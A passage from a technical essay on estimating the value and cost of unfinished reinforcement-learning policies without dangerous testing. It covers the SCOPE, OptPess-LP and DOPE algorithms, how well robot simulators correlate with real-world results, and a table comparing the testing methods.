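The SCOPE algorithm first uses recorded data to estimate the rewards and costs that follow each action under π. It then works backwards from the last step. In each state it finds the action probabilities that minimise variance while keeping the expected remaining cost within 1 + ε times that of π. The tester runs the resulting policy and reweights its data.

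Each of these smaller problems has a solution, because π itself always meets the limit. For the same reason, the variance is never higher than in a direct test of π. Chen and colleagues prove both results and show that the cost limit holds over whole episodes. They also relax the coverage condition by letting μ leave out any action whose expected future reward under π is exactly zero, which doesn't bias the estimate. For example, a tester never has to try an action that is known to always lead to a crash with no reward.

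Their experiments used ε = 0 so that data collection would cost no more than a direct test. The average cost per episode was 14 per cent lower than in a direct test on a simulated grid with 1,000 states, and 15 per cent lower on one with 27,000 states. A method that only minimised variance incurred about 60 per cent more cost than a direct test. For five simulated robot tasks, the table shows the total cost of matching the accuracy that a direct test reaches at a cost of 1,000. Each result is an average over 900 runs.

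| Task | SCOPE | Variance reduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 746 | 1,136 |
| Hopper | 552 | 824 |
| Double pendulum | 681 | 1,014 |
| Pendulum | 425 | 615 |
| Walker | 694 | 1,031 |

SCOPE reduced the cost by between 25.4 and 57.5 per cent. The method that ignored safety incurred a higher cost than running the policy on three of the five tasks.

The weakness is that a dangerous policy gets a loose limit. The clumsy policy falls in 30 per cent of episodes, so with ε = 0 the tester may also cause falls in 30 per cent of episodes. SCOPE would run the clumsy policy unchanged, because the data have to include its only action and any other action adds noise. The tester can use a fixed limit such as κ instead, but Chen and colleagues warn that there may then be no data-collecting policy that meets it. At κ = 0.05, the tester could take the clumsy route in one in six episodes, and at κ = 0 they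 could not test it at all.

SCOPE also depends on the recorded data it starts from. The theorems assume correct estimates of the values and costs, and with too little data the chosen policy may be inaccurate. Chen and colleagues then recommend testing π directly as a safe backup, but if π is unfinished and its risk is unknown, this is the test the tester wanted to avoid.

### Adding a margin to the estimated cost

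A tester can use a model of the environment learned from past episodes to estimate the cost of any policy without running it. The model may be wrong where data are scarce, so two algorithms from 2021, OptPess-LP and DOPE, add a margin for uncertainty. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) presents OptPess-LP, and DOPE comes from Bura and colleagues. Both are learning algorithms, but before each episode they must decide which policies are safe to run, as a tester does.

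In OptPess-LP, the cautious cost of taking action a in state s is

estimated cost + (1 + T·S) · √(Z/N(s, a)),

where S is the number of states, N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state and at that step, and Z grows slowly with the size of the problem and the number of episodes. The factor T·S allows for errors in the estimated transitions as well as in the cost. A policy passes if its total cautious cost in the model is at most κ. The algorithm then runs the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that pass, adds the new data to the model and repeats.

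With no data, the margins are so large that even a perfectly safe policy appears to break the limit, so no policy passes. Because the agent still has to run something, both algorithms start from a known safe policy. Its expected cost must be strictly below κ, because the agent can explore only by using the slack between the two.

Running "always long" never provides data about the short route, but it shrinks the margin on the long route, which frees some of the tolerance for trying the short one. Suppose the agent has established that the long route is harmless and assumes that the untried short route always ends in a fall. At κ = 0.05, it can take the short route in 5 per cent of episodes. After 300 trials of the short route with 30 falls, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the risk of a fall at about 17 per cent, so the agent can take that route in 29 per cent of episodes. With more data, this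 share approaches 50 per cent, the share under the best feasible policy.

OptPess-LP keeps every policy it runs within the limit with probability at least 1 − δ, and DOPE does so with probability at least 1 − 5δ. The limit applies to expected cost, so the 30 falls in the example are consistent with both guarantees. The OptPess-LP paper also contains a second algorithm, for designers who know the cost of some safe policy but not the policy itself. This algorithm tightens the limit by an amount that shrinks over time. It can break the real limit early on, but the total violation stays below a constant however long learning continues.

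The margins in OptPess-LP are very conservative. In the two-route example with κ = 0.05, δ = 0.05 and ten million planned episodes, the margin on the first move alone is about 67/√N. OptPess-LP would take the long route more than seven million times before it first considered the short one.

In simulations, Bura and colleagues also found that OptPess-LP stayed with the known policy for long periods. DOPE starts with the known policy too, but the theoretical bound on how long it does so is lower by a factor of S. It then explores more readily because it plans with the most favourable transition probabilities that the data allow, while still adding a penalty to costs. They compared the two algorithms on a three-state problem and a media-streaming problem, in which a device had to keep its buffer filled while limiting its use of an expensive fast connection. Neither algorithm broke the limit,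 but DOPE lost much less reward. An algorithm without the penalty often broke the limit.

For a tester, only the cost estimates are conservative. Both algorithms overestimate the reward of rarely tried actions to encourage exploration, so their reward estimates are a poor guarantee of a policy's value. A tester who wants a lower bound on value has to subtract a margin from the reward instead. The theory also covers only problems with finitely many states and actions, and the margins become useless when most states are rarely visited.

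### Simulation

A simulator lets the tester run any policy without physical harm, but its scores are useful only if they resemble scores from the real world. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* compares three simulators with a real robot arm on nine tabletop tasks. The five policies tested were vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The comparison used 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real runs, with changes to the scene's appearance, its layout, the wording of the instruction or the objects.

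| Simulator | Average correlation of success rates (Pearson) | Average correlation of rankings (Spearman) |
|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.402 | 0.400 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.725 | 0.575 |
| REALM | 0.785 | 0.700 |
| REALM, after adapting the policies | 0.878 | 0.875 |

The averages combine very different results. VLA-Arena's ranking of the policies matched the real one exactly when the instructions changed, but had zero correlation with it when the scene's appearance changed. With only five policies, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the rank correlation by 0.1, so small differences between simulators mean little.

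For the last row, the researchers trained each policy briefly on demonstrations from the simulator, so that it would not fail just because the images looked unfamiliar. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With twenty, the policies' simulated weaknesses matched their real ones less well than with no adaptation. Adaptation also changes the policy, so the tested policy is not exactly the one that will be deployed.

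Developers of newer simulators report higher correlations for their own systems. Many of these are world models, which generate video of what would happen after each action. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.989 over eight policies, and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 over six for its model. *WorldComposer* (2026), which builds simulated variants of real scenes, reports 0.91 over three tasks. The policies and tasks differ, so these figures don't show that the newer systems are better than REALM. I would give more weight to the three-way comparison because it tested simulators that other groups had built.

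Even a perfect correlation between simulated and real scores doesn't show how large the simulator's error is, since subtracting 20 points from every simulated score leaves the correlation unchanged. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team checked a video model against more than 1,600 real trials. The model ranked eight versions of a robot policy accurately, but simulated success rates were lower than real ones. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), simulated scores were slightly higher than real ones. A tester therefore can't assume that a simulator's score is conservative.

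Simulation is good at finding hazards that would be too dangerous to stage. The DeepMind team edited images of a robot's workspace to add people and sharp objects. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it did so with scissors still on the keyboard. The team then reproduced both failures on a real robot with props. But finding no failures in simulation does not put an upper limit on the real rate of harm. The simulated episodes lasted only eight seconds, objects sometimes appeared from nowhere, and contact with small objects was hard to simulate, although many accidents involve contact.

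Validating a simulator also requires real runs, which carry the same risks as any other test in M. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) explains that simulated scenes are hard to recreate accurately in the real world, and its own validation covers one task and three policies.

### Choosing a method

| Method | What the tester must know or have | Direction of bias | Variance | Possible harm during the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
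| Stricter environment | all direct ways into danger, and a reliable safeguard | reward: either way with resets; harm: never too low | like ordinary runs | none if the safeguard works |
| Reweighting existing data | action probabilities of the old policy | none with coverage; without it, cost can look too low | high, especially in long episodes | none beyond the original data collection |
| SaVeR | a safe baseline, its constraint value and the transition probabilities | little with enough data | close to the lowest possible under its safety rule | limited on average, relative to the baseline |
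| SCOPE | enough recorded data to estimate values and costs | none with its coverage condition | no higher than a direct test, if the estimates are right | up to 1 + ε times that of the tested policy |
| OptPess-LP and DOPE | a policy strictly below the limit, and its cost | cost too high; reward too high for rarely tried actions | low confidence shows up as wide margins | expected cost within κ, with high probability |
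| Simulation | a validated simulator | either way | low, because runs are cheap | none, except in validation |

Reweighting suits recommendation and advertising systems, which have short episodes, large records and policies that already vary their choices. SaVeR fits applications where good results can make up for bad ones, such as website sales, but not driving, where safe trips don't make up for a crash. SCOPE is useful when the policy's own risk is acceptable and the tester mainly wants an efficient way to get an accurate estimate. The cautious models of OptPess-LP and DOPE suit small problems with many episodes, where some harm is tolerable.

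The stricter environment is usually the best choice for a physical machine whose unfinished policies might do serious damage, if engineers can build a reliable safeguard. It is the only method in the table that lets the tester run a dangerous policy on the real machine without harm. Simulation is a sensible first step because it can eliminate poor policies and reveal hazards the safeguard has to cover.

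The tester can also estimate other policies' trigger rates and stopping scores without further runs, by reweighting the data from M_0 up to each run's first trigger. This works as long as the tested policy sometimes takes the actions the others would take.
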